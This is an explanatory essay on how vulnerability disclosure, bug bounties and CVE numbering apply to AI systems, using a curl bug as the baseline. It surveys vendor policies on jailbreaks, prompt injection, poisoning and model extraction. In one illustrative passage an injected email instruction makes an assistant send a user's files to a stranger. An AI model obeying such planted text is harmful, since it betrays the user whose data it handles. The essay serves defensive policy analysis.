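# Vulnerability disclosure and remediation for AI systems: who must report, repair and bear the risk

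## How software flaws are reported and fixed, and what machine learning changes

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a product's makers about a security weakness in it and, later, telling the public. Software companies and security researchers argued over it for decades before most of them settled into a routine. They developed that routine for programs that engineers write line by line. People regularly find weaknesses in AI systems too, and the routine fits some of these flaws well and others badly. When a flaw isn't repaired, the organisations and people who rely on the system carry the risk.

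*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled vulnerability reports for many years. "Flaw" is a broader term that also covers breaches of safety and similar policies, and it does not require an attacker. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in answer to an honest question has a flaw. An incident is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred.

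The established process is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the maker gets time to fix it before the public is told. The order matters because announcing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers until there is one. Staying silent is also risky, since users remain exposed to a danger they don't know about and someone else may find the same flaw. CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem" and offers no formula for balancing these risks.

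### One bug, from discovery to patch

curl is a free program and software library that moves data across the internet. It runs on hundreds of operating systems, and a small team maintains it. On 15 September 2026 that team received a report of one of the most serious curl bugs in years, which its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, later described on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. curl went on using a piece of memory after releasing it, an error that programmers call a use-after-free. In rare circumstances a malicious server could get its own data into that memory while curl was uploading a file, and so run code on the uploader's machine.

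Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic discovered the flaw using the company's new scanner for open-source code. Tong was both the finder (the person or group that discovers a flaw) and the reporter. CERT/CC treats these as separate roles, although one person often fills both.

A finder owes the vendor a report that the vendor can act on. Stenberg asks for a few plain sentences, in the reporter's own words, explaining the flaw and the harm it does. He also wants the range of affected versions and a script that triggers the fault. A suggested patch is welcome even if it is only 80 per cent complete. The finder should then stay reachable, because questions can go on for months, and keep the flaw private until the vendor has had a fair chance to repair it.

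The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the product. Under curl's disclosure policy, the security team first tells the reporter that a person has seen the report, then investigates and explains its reasons if it rejects the claim. CERT/CC also advises vendors to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw means well, which vendors have not always done.

Tong's report included everything needed to reproduce the failure, and the curl team confirmed the bug within hours. The team rated the severity HIGH, the second-highest of its four levels, rather than CRITICAL because an attack required so many conditions at once that a crash was the more likely result.

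CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* divides repair into five steps: isolate the fault in the code, change the code, test the change, package it and distribute it. Isolating the fault can take longer than the reporter expects, because a report often describes only one of several routes to the faulty code, and the same code sometimes appears in another company's product. For serious bugs, the curl team works in a copy of the code that only it and the reporter can see. In this case, it cut the wait for the next release from eight weeks to six, but went no faster for fear that rushing would introduce new mistakes. The team released the fix in curl 8.23.0.

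This case did not need a coordinator, a body that passes reports between finders and vendors. Finders turn to one when a vendor does not respond, when they and the vendor disagree, or when a flaw affects many vendors who must all fix it before any of them discloses it. CERT/CC often fills this role. A coordinator checks the report, identifies other affected vendors and holds the parties to a common disclosure date. Coordination gets harder as the number of parties grows, since each additional one makes a leak more likely.

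curl does give some advance notice. At most seven days before a release, the team sends a draft of its announcement to a mailing list for the makers of Linux distributions, who package curl for millions of machines. At most 48 hours before, it moves the fix into the public code. On the day itself it publishes an advisory stating what the problem is, which versions have it, what users can do and who deserves credit. In curl's *CVE-2026-7168* (2026), for example, the team explains in a few lines how curl could pass login data meant for one proxy server to another, and what limits the damage.

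A release protects users only after it is installed. Installing it is the duty of the deployer, the organisation that uses the product, and can be delayed. Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps a public table for each known flaw. For a different memory bug in curl, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* listed the two development branches as fixed while bookworm and trixie, the releases that most Debian users run, were still vulnerable. CERT/CC treats this last stage as a separate activity, vulnerability management, which starts once deployers have learned from disclosure that they need to act.

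### Numbers, scores, money and legal protection

All these parties refer to a bug by its CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that they know they are discussing the same one. Tong's bug is CVE-2026-92392. The American non-profit MITRE leads the programme and lets other organisations, including curl, assign numbers for their own products.

Government agencies and commercial scanning tools can easily miss a weakness that has no CVE identifier. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that US government rules requiring agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities usually mean, in practice, those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier. Commercial scanning tools also rely on these identifiers. They detect which version of a program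 a machine runs and look up the CVE identifiers that apply to that version.

Organisations with thousands of open entries also need to decide what to repair first. Many rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The curl team refuses to use CVSS, which it considers broken, and says that choosing between four severity levels is already hard enough. Other organisations assign CVSS scores to curl's bugs anyway.

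Some vendors run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. The US government ran its first, "Hack the Pentagon", in 2016. The curl project had one until the end of January 2026, and daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) confirms that payments will not resume.

Legal protection matters more to some finders than money does. Anyone can download curl and test it at home, but a person who probes an online service is working on somebody else's computer, and in many countries doing that without permission can lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge. A safe harbor is a promise, or a law, that protects finders who act in good faith. In a 2021 working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto of Stanford University explain that a vendor's policy usually lists the systems and methods it permits and sets how long the finder must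 wait before publishing, and that a finder who keeps to those terms will not face legal liability. Safe harbors are directly relevant to AI because people reach most of the leading models through online services.

A project may stop handling some reports privately when it lacks the labour to do so. Since 26 October 2026, the curl team has asked reporters to file anything below HIGH severity in public, where attackers can read it before a fix ships. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that AI tools have set off an avalanche of reports and the maintainers cannot keep up. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below HIGH. He accepts that the change gives attackers a slightly longer window, but sees no way to avoid it.

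### What the routine takes for granted

Security staff distinguish a fix from a mitigation. A fix removes the flaw, either because the vendor changes the faulty code or because the deployer retires the product. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful, for instance by filtering the program's input or switching off the affected feature. The danger that remains after both is called residual risk. CERT/CC regards mitigation as a stopgap and says a full fix is preferable in nearly all cases.

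The flaw in curl could be fully fixed for three reasons. The product had an identifiable owner, a team with a published address and the authority to change the code. The fault was reproducible, so the team could observe it and later turn Tong's package into a test. The cause was confined to one piece of code, which kept a memory reference that curl should have dropped.

Administrators could then use the version number to tell who was exposed. curl publishes machine-readable records of affected versions. One record, for a minor leak published on 14 October 2026, lists 7.86.0 as a version that introduced the flaw and 8.22.0 as the last one affected. An administrator can check all of a company's machines against those numbers. Anyone who installed the patch was no longer exposed to the flaw.

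Plenty of ordinary software falls short of this. When the mistake is in a shared communications protocol, every product that follows the protocol inherits it. Many internet-connected household devices accept no updates at all. Even after curl releases a patch, work on the flaw may continue, because researchers now run AI tools over the fixes in each release to look for omissions. But in all these cases vendors and finders recognise the same norm, and they mostly know what they would do if they could.

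### The parts of a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system has four parts. The training data are the examples the system learns from. The training algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until they capture patterns in those examples. The trained model is the saved numbers. The fourth part is the ordinary software around the model, such as the libraries that run it, the interface people use, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and often connections to email, files or other programs.

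Mistakes in the software surrounding a model raise no new difficulty. Spring and colleagues give the example of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, in which a memory-handling mistake received a CVE identifier in the normal way. Flaws in the model itself are harder to diagnose, because an engineer can read curl's code to find out why it did something but learns little from reading a model's numbers. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes that the workings of AI systems are often opaque even to their developers.

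Several parties may stand between the company that trained a model and the person the model harms. For example, a model provider might train a language model and sell access to an insurance company, the deployer, which builds the model into its claims service. A claims handler is the user. The affected person is a claimant whose honest claim the system marks as fraud, and who may never learn that a model was involved. With curl, the deployer could install the new version. Here, the insurer cannot change the provider's model, and the claimant cannot change either the model or the claims service.

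Five kinds of attack come up again and again:

- In evasion, an attacker changes an input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misjudges it.
- In poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful.
- In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and builds a copy from the answers.
- In prompt injection, a model wrongly follows text from an outside source, such as a web page or an email, as if it were an instruction.
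- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Machine learning complicates the usual process of reporting and fixing software flaws. When a weakness comes from the training method itself, it is hard to say who is responsible for it, because developers everywhere use the same published techniques and no one in particular answers for them. A deployer that builds on another company's model may also have received it as a file it cannot inspect.

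Reproducing a fault is harder too. Language models commonly generate text partly at random, so an input that causes a failure once may not cause it again. An outsider may not know which model a service runs. Training spreads a model's behaviour across its parameters, so engineers usually have no specific section of code to correct.

A deployer can learn less from a model's version number than from curl's, because customers often adapt models to their own data and an attack developed on one model may work on others that share no version history with it. According to *Securing AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defenders of traditional software can find out whether they have a vulnerability without exploiting it. That seems less true of machine-learning systems, which are more likely to be tailored to their users. The paper concludes that disclosures should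 include working demonstrations more often and aim to inform the users of these systems as well as the vendors.

After talking with AI developers, CERT/CC reports that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability in an AI system would mean. A vendor that runs the only copy of its software as an online service can change it for most customers at once, without the wait that Debian's users face, but it must first have a change worth making.

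### Early proposals, 2018 to 2021

In February 2017, AI researchers and security specialists met in Oxford to discuss how criminals and hostile states might use AI. The 26-author report that followed a year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt mostly with AI as a weapon, but an appendix covered weaknesses in AI systems themselves. In its discussion of "AI 0-day" disclosure (a 0-day is a vulnerability that defenders don't yet know about), Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether security researchers' practice of reporting flaws privately should extend to AI.

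If it should, they wanted to know whom a finder should notify, how much notice to give before publishing, and which institutions would ensure that somebody acted on the warning. They also asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system. They worried that a defence might need more computing power or make the model less accurate, and that attackers would move on while developers weighed these drawbacks. They asked, too, whether everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private disclosure unnecessary. Finally, they wondered whether governments or charities might pay bounties where vendors would not, for instance for free machine-learning software that no company owns.

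Brundage and colleagues listed all of this as questions for future research. At the time, the best-known attacks were laboratory demonstrations against image classifiers, and systems that hold conversations or operate other software were not yet in wide use. Two years later, Spring and colleagues considered one of these questions in a thought experiment about giving CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning.

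Dempsey and Grotto's working paper of November 2021 concluded that AI vulnerabilities already belonged within existing disclosure practice, and that vendors and agencies need not wait for agreement on how to number or score them. Security professionals define their subject by three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Dempsey and Grotto reviewed the known attacks and found that each threatened at least one of these. An attacker who reconstructs training data from a model breaches confidentiality. Poisoning and evasion damage integrity because they make the system return wrong results. If the operator then loses trust in the system and takes it offline, availability is lost too. Dempsey and Grotto limited their conclusion to deliberate attacks and left failures without an attacker as a separate question.

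Their recommendations were mainly for the US government. They wanted officials to state that AI was covered by a 2020 directive, which had ordered federal agencies to publish disclosure policies. They also proposed that suppliers list any ready-made models inside an AI product, much as some software vendors list their components. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the website Lawfare, Dempsey (2021) acknowledged that AI should not need a special mention if it is just software, but that many organisations would overlook it without one. He therefore proposed naming AI explicitly for the time being.

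The main difficulty for the working paper's position appears in the paper itself. Finders delay publication to give the vendor time for a repair, but Dempsey and Grotto acknowledged that many weaknesses in models had no known repair. They cited defensive distillation, a defence that other researchers defeated soon after it was proposed, using three new attacks that succeeded every time. When no repair is known, the vendor may be no safer however long the finder waits. Dempsey and Grotto therefore expected AI vendors and deployers to rely more on reducing the impact of attacks and, more often than with ordinary software, to withdraw a model or never deploy it.

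So their argument from the three properties supports sending AI reports through the existing channel, but it does not show that the vendor receiving them can do what the curl team did, or that vendors will accept such reports at all. Four years later, Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors to see whether they accept such reports.

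## Which AI flaws vendors agree to receive

A finder can follow the usual routine only if the vendor has an address for reports and accepts reports of that kind of flaw. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh found that 96 of the 264 AI vendors they studied (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting flaws, not even a security email address. Another 40 per cent ran bug bounties, 16 per cent took reports without paying for them, and 8 per cent (21 vendors) gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

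### How the Edinburgh team gathered and read the policies

The team took its vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm whose customers use the lists to decide what to buy. It combined nine categories, including model providers, code assistants and data-science platforms, and counted each company once. It excluded firms that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, the team searched the main bounty platforms, the web and a collection of security.txt files, in which websites publish their security contacts, and then checked the company's own site. These searches produced 168 documents.

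To test how consistently they sorted policy text into categories, two authors independently classified the same 100 of 422 passages about AI. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement. One author then classified the rest. The team also recovered older versions of the policies, mostly from the Internet Archive, and counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. It compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, and with 260 papers on AI attacks from four security conferences.

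A vendor's published policy doesn't always reflect what it does. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also had no access to private bounties or internal testing. Their sample over-represents established products, and a preliminary look suggested that smaller firms using off-the-shelf AI had not yet addressed AI flaws in their policies. Probably fewer than 18 per cent of all companies that sell products containing AI therefore mention AI flaws in their policies.

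The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups: 46 proactive, 115 silent and 103 restrictive. Only nine of the proactive vendors, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, added AI products or flaw types to an existing list. The remaining eight, OpenAI among them, excluded AI issues from their bounties but offered a form or email address for reporting them without payment. The silent vendors' policies never mentioned AI, although 49 of these vendors used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, where finders can select an AI category when they submit.

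Only seven of the 103 "restrictive" vendors had decided to turn AI reports away, and one of them, Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 had no channel for any kind of report. Some may be young firms that haven't set up a security process yet, and Piao and colleagues recommend that they at least publish an email address.

Model providers did better than other vendors. Of these providers, 48 per cent addressed AI flaws in their disclosure policies, and only 8 per cent had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of data-science and machine-learning platforms. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent included a safe harbor, as did 18 per cent of the others. Someone who tests a hosted model may therefore lack both guidance and legal protection if the vendor's policy does not mention AI.

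### Acceptance by type of flaw

Among vendors that named a particular type of AI flaw, the share that accepted reports of it varied greatly by type. The table gives Piao and colleagues' counts and the rates calculated from them.

| Type of flaw | Vendors accepting it | Vendors excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
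| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper gives the figure for harmful output as 45 per cent in its opening summary and 42 per cent in the body, and the figure for hallucination as 17 per cent in the summary and 14 per cent in the body. The counts support 45 per cent for harmful output and 14 per cent for hallucination.

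These rates are based on small numbers of vendors and exclude those that never mentioned the flaw. Ten vendors accepted reports of harmful output, which is 45 per cent of those that mentioned it but less than 4 per cent of the whole sample. Only one vendor accepted reports of hallucination.

Still, the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is too wide to be noise. Vendors were more willing to accept flaws they described by consequence, such as somebody reading another customer's data, than flaws they described by mechanism, such as prompt injection or jailbreaks. Both descriptions can fit the same event. If a planted instruction in an email makes an assistant send a user's files to a stranger, the finder could report it as unauthorised data access, which all nine vendors that listed it accepted, or as prompt injection, which four of fourteen excluded.

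Defining flaws by their consequences has an advantage over defining them by mechanism, because vendors have already promised to prevent those consequences. A company that stores customers' files has promised to keep them private, whatever technique a thief uses. Piao and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. They argue that if either attack leaks sensitive data, the vendor should pay to fix it. Staff can also confirm that a file reached the wrong person without understanding why the model sent it, and the victim is clearly someone other than the finder. None of this can be established from the mechanism alone, since a prompt injection might empty a mailbox or might only change a chatbot's tone.

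When Microsoft added AI to its severity ratings, it explained that many AI flaws already fit existing categories (Microsoft, 2023). For example, stealing a model's weights from a badly configured storage account was information disclosure, and altering the stored weights was tampering. In its current ratings, Microsoft grades prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection that steals another user's data is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click.

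Nobody has tested this by sending vendors the same flaw under two descriptions, so the table can't show how much the wording alone matters. Finders also can't always choose a description that vendors are more likely to accept. For example, a chatbot that invents a drug dose hasn't leaked anything or changed anyone's account, so the finder has no security consequence to report.

### The reasons vendors give for exclusion

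In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrable security impact. Seven said the reported behaviour was expected, five said they could not reproduce it, and two said they could not fix it directly. Four more, including GitHub, accepted the risk because they judged it low. Outsiders can't check that judgement without the vendor's risk estimate.

Lack of impact is a fair objection to many reports. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) accepted that jailbreaks do real harm, but explained that Google had excluded them partly because they typically affect only the session of the person who performs them. When a user gets a chatbot to swear at them, it is hard to identify a victim. But the objection fails when a jailbreak endangers people outside the conversation, for example by extracting help with a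 biological weapon. Both OpenAI and Anthropic pay for certain jailbreaks of this kind.

Amazon similarly said that hallucinations and related problems had no clear impact on an application's security. That is correct in the usual sense of "security", and it is a reason to send these reports to a different team, but the distinction doesn't help someone who has acted on a false answer.

The argument that a behaviour is expected is stronger for hallucinations than for jailbreaks. Language models are known to state plausible falsehoods, and no engineer has made an identifiable mistake when one does. In a jailbreak, someone gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The developer may have expected that someone would succeed, but the output still breaks a rule the developer set.

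Google's version of this argument gave the Edinburgh paper its title. Piao and colleagues quote the line that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features" as an example of how vendors put content safety out of scope. In Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, however, the line introduces a programme that invites reports of abuse risks. Google says there that it often shouldn't switch off a feature because people can misuse it, and should instead protect the feature against large-scale misuse. Google is therefore explaining why the remedy differs from an ordinary patch, not giving a reason to refuse the report.

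Staff who check reports have trouble reproducing the flaws. Brown and Jaycox describe cases where even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was not enough to do so. Closely related models can answer the same question differently, and further training can make a flaw disappear and return. When staff can't reproduce a flaw, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the finder did, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred attempts.

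A rare failure can still be dangerous because attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If the attack sits on a web page that a thousand people's AI assistants read, it would succeed against about a hundred of them. Asking finders for a measured success rate and the number of attempts would make more sense than rejecting whatever fails on the first try. Better records also help. Microsoft asks finders in its *Copilot Bounty Program* to include the identifier of the conversation in which the fault appeared, which should spare staff some guessing.

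The remaining objection is that no direct fix exists. According to the Edinburgh team, OpenAI's policy stated that model safety issues do not fit bounties well because they are not standalone faults that the company can fix directly. Google had a related worry that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, and that a programme that pays the first person to report each bug needs a way to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Both are good reasons not to offer an open-ended reward for every jailbreak.

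They are weaker reasons for not reading the reports. According to Brown and Jaycox, Google received more than 140 reports in the first year of its rewards for generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to put a mitigation in place. That was close to the rate across Google's other programmes. Jailbreaks were out of scope, so the figure can't show how often jailbreak reports would have been useful, but it does show that reports about an unpredictable model can still be useful.

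### What policies cover and what goes wrong in public

The incidents that reach the public are often the kinds that vendors exclude. Of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, 26 per cent involved discrimination or toxic content and 15 per cent involved misinformation. Together these content-safety problems made up 41 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about them. OpenAI accounted for 26 per cent of company mentions in misinformation incidents, and its policy put such problems strictly out of scope. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs used in evasion), which accounted for less than a tenth of reported incidents.

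Academic security research emphasizes much the same flaws as vendors do. More than half of the conference papers dealt with attacks on models, such as poisoning, extraction and adversarial examples. Vendors took longer to add these attacks to their policies than academics took to find them. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The earliest AI-related policy change the team found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product.

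The mismatch between vendors' policies and actual incidents is probably smaller than the figures suggest. Journalists notice when a chatbot spreads a political falsehood, but a company may quietly fix a data leak or never detect it. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Incident Database shares this bias. They also point out that a vendor without a written rule on AI attacks may have handled them under its general terms. But even if the true share of content-safety incidents were half the recorded share, it would still be about four times the share of vendors willing to accept reports about them.

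The paper recommends that vendors track safety problems through dedicated reporting channels and by monitoring how people use their products, and share the data so that outside researchers can study the harm. It does not conclude that vendors should open their bounties to all of these problems. A bounty rewards the first person to find a particular fault, but if a model disparages some group in one answer out of ten thousand, the vendor learns little from a single example. The vendor needs to know how often this happens and whether the rate is rising, which tracking can show.

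Monitoring still lets the vendor decide what to count and publish, which is presumably why the recommendation includes sharing data. It is also likely to miss people who never use the product. If a chatbot falsely says a woman has a criminal record, for example, she may have no account from which to send feedback.

### What has changed since August 2025

Piao and colleagues presented the study at USENIX Security in 2026, but it covers the policies as of August 2025. Since then, the largest vendors have become clearer about which attacks on AI products they will pay for, especially attacks on agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf). None of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic offers the general public a reward for an ordinary jailbreak.

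OpenAI has moved furthest toward accepting such reports. In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. The one-in-ten attack described earlier would not qualify. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so the old objection about fixability still limits what it accepts. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems.

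OpenAI pays much more for a small class of jailbreaks through a private programme. In 2026, it made its biology bounty permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. To earn it, a finder must defeat a fixed biosafety challenge with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many requests. Because the challenge is fixed in advance, everyone knows what counts as success, which avoids much of Google's difficulty with counting jailbreaks.

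*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI's schemes because outsiders cannot see which safety reports the company has accepted or why. It adds that, in the earlier version of the biology bounty, finders had to apply, show relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easier to defend for biological weapons than for most subjects, but it may prevent a paid finder from warning anyone else.

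Anthropic's approach has changed less. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company closed one invitation-only jailbreak bounty and started another for the filters on its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now describes an ongoing scheme, run through HackerOne, that still seeks universal jailbreaks that can get past those filters. The company also wants it to be the central channel for reporting jailbreaks already circulating in public. The Effective Altruism Forum post puts the top reward at $35,000. As of June 2026, *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, still listed Anthropic's programme as invitation-only.

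Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, having previously handled many of them under its abuse rules. Two Google security managers conceded that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new rules exclude prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as categories. But they offer up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A prompt injection that does either would seem to qualify because of its effect.

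Google asks users to report harmful content through the feedback buttons inside its products because the buttons record the model version and context, which its safety teams need for diagnosis and later training (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). *How we're securing the AI frontier*, the source of that explanation, also puts Google's total payments for AI flaws at more than $430,000. Much of that probably came from an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, where Google awarded over $400,000 for some 70 reports (Google, *VRP 2025 Year in Review*).

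Machine-written reports, which overwhelmed curl's maintainers, have become a problem for Google too. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Google suspended most of its bounty for open-source software until 2027, because automated submissions were increasing and the great majority were invalid. Google kept its AI programme open, but a vendor that can't keep up with false reports about ordinary code has little incentive to invite reports of AI flaws, which are harder to check.

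Microsoft has widened its general bounty rules but kept the AI exclusions. Since December 2025, under a policy Microsoft (2025) calls "In Scope by Default", any critical flaw that directly and demonstrably affects its online services has been eligible for a reward, even if the code belongs to someone else. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the change had led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards by August 2026, though those totals cover all kinds of software.

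Microsoft still won't normally pay for reports that its Copilot assistant produces harmful content, leaks the hidden instructions that steer it, or is open to prompt injections that affect only the attacker. It does accept most content reports through its security portal, under the heading "AI derived harm". Microsoft decides whether each one is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity. This is close to the dedicated safety channel the Edinburgh team recommended, although the team also wanted vendors to share what they learn.

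Microsoft pays more for older kinds of flaw in Copilot. Its top award is $30,000, for code injection and one other long-established type of attack, while manipulating the model's responses earns at most $8,000. This isn't typical of the industry. Of the 33 bounties Piao and colleagues found with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other software, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most comparable ones, and four paid less. However, no vendor's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one.

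Finders also have to work out which company's rules apply. Microsoft tells them to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but a Copilot user usually can't tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the software Microsoft built around it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another firm's model either pass reports on to the provider or disclose which models they use and direct finders to the right policy.

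## Naming and scoring a flaw in a model

After a vendor accepts a report about ordinary software, the flaw usually gets a CVE identifier and a severity score. In a thought experiment about machine learning, Spring and colleagues considered assigning the identifier to either a learning algorithm or an individual trained model.

### An algorithm that nobody owns

In March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about a flawed type of algorithm, warning that attackers can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC issues its own VU numbers and can assign them to problems that CVE does not cover.

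Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A program measures how wrong the network's answers are, adjusts each of the network's numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The goal is to find the numbers θ that minimise the average loss L(f(θ, x), y), where x is an input, y is its correct label and f(θ, x) is the network's answer. Finding the exact minimum is often impractical, so gradient descent produces a good approximation instead.

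If a network trained this way labels an input x as y, an attacker can find another input x′ that differs from x by less than a small amount ε but gets a different label that the attacker chose. CERT/CC estimated that this takes anywhere from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. Researchers had already made speech recognition software transcribe words nobody said, and had used specially made glasses to get face recognition software to identify the wearer as someone else. In 2019, on a closed course, other researchers used stickers on the road to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

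CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended protecting the system around the model and training models on examples of attacks, which makes them harder to fool but offers no guarantee. It notified no vendors because its note did not describe a particular product, and it left the severity fields blank.

### What the numbering rules require

Numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, share a rulebook. Spring and colleagues applied its 2020 edition to VU#425163. Most of the provisions they relied on remain in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 2026.

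Under the 2020 rules, something counted as a vulnerability if the vendor considered it one in its own product. Gradient descent, which researchers have used to train neural networks since the 1980s, has no vendor. Spring and colleagues compared it with MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files, which has a CVE identifier because attackers can make two files with the same fingerprint. A standards body maintains the MD5 specification, while nobody maintains gradient descent. The researchers who have used it are the closest thing to a vendor, but it would be odd to make them responsible for maintaining it.

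Even abandoned software can receive identifiers, but an identifier is less useful when there is no owner. When a communications protocol gets an identifier, everyone can see that the protocol's designers must repair it, but an identifier for gradient descent would not make anyone responsible for a repair.

A numbering authority can also decide for itself that a flaw violates a product's security policy. Every classifier makes some mistakes, so a classifier's security policy would have to set a tolerable error rate. An attacker who can produce a normally rare mistake on demand would violate that policy. Spring and colleagues found this argument reasonable but warned that statistical policies can be hard for security analysts to reason about.

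The authority must then decide how many identifiers to assign. The main test is whether one flaw can be fixed without fixing another. Two web browsers with the same kind of memory error get separate identifiers because each maker repairs its own code. When products inherit a flaw from a shared specification, the authority asks whether the specification can be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. For example, computer arithmetic with fractions has known errors, but programmers know how to handle them, so a program that mishandles them is at fault. If the specification cannot be used securely, one identifier covers every affected product.

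Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so a single identifier would cover every product with a classifier trained that way, from photo apps to self-driving cars. If researchers later found a reliable defence, the same rule would require separate identifiers for the products that hadn't adopted it.

Spring and colleagues concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, VU#425163 should get a CVE identifier. But when they discussed it with CERT/CC's analysts, several people, including some of the authors, thought it belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) instead. CWE is a catalogue of types of mistake, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, whereas a CVE identifier refers to a particular case. The dissenters were concerned that the flaw had no owner. They also noted that some models never receive input from an attacker,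 so the use of gradient descent doesn't prove that a product is exploitable. And many organisations must promptly fix every flaw that has a CVE identifier, but the only known remedy for this one was general layered defence.

That last point would matter most to a deployer. Under such a rule, a US agency would have an open entry for every neural classifier it ran and no patch to close it. Authorities should assign identifiers even when no fix exists, according to the current rulebook. Spring and colleagues left the disagreement unresolved and were unsure whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

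### Numbering the trained model instead

A trained model is easier to treat as a product because it is a file, usually with a version and a publisher. Spring and colleagues used the example of a T-shirt on which other researchers had printed a pattern that hid the wearer from two popular person detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. They named their imaginary identifier "CVE-tee". They noted that CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by improving the feature's machine-learning models, might already be a real precedent.

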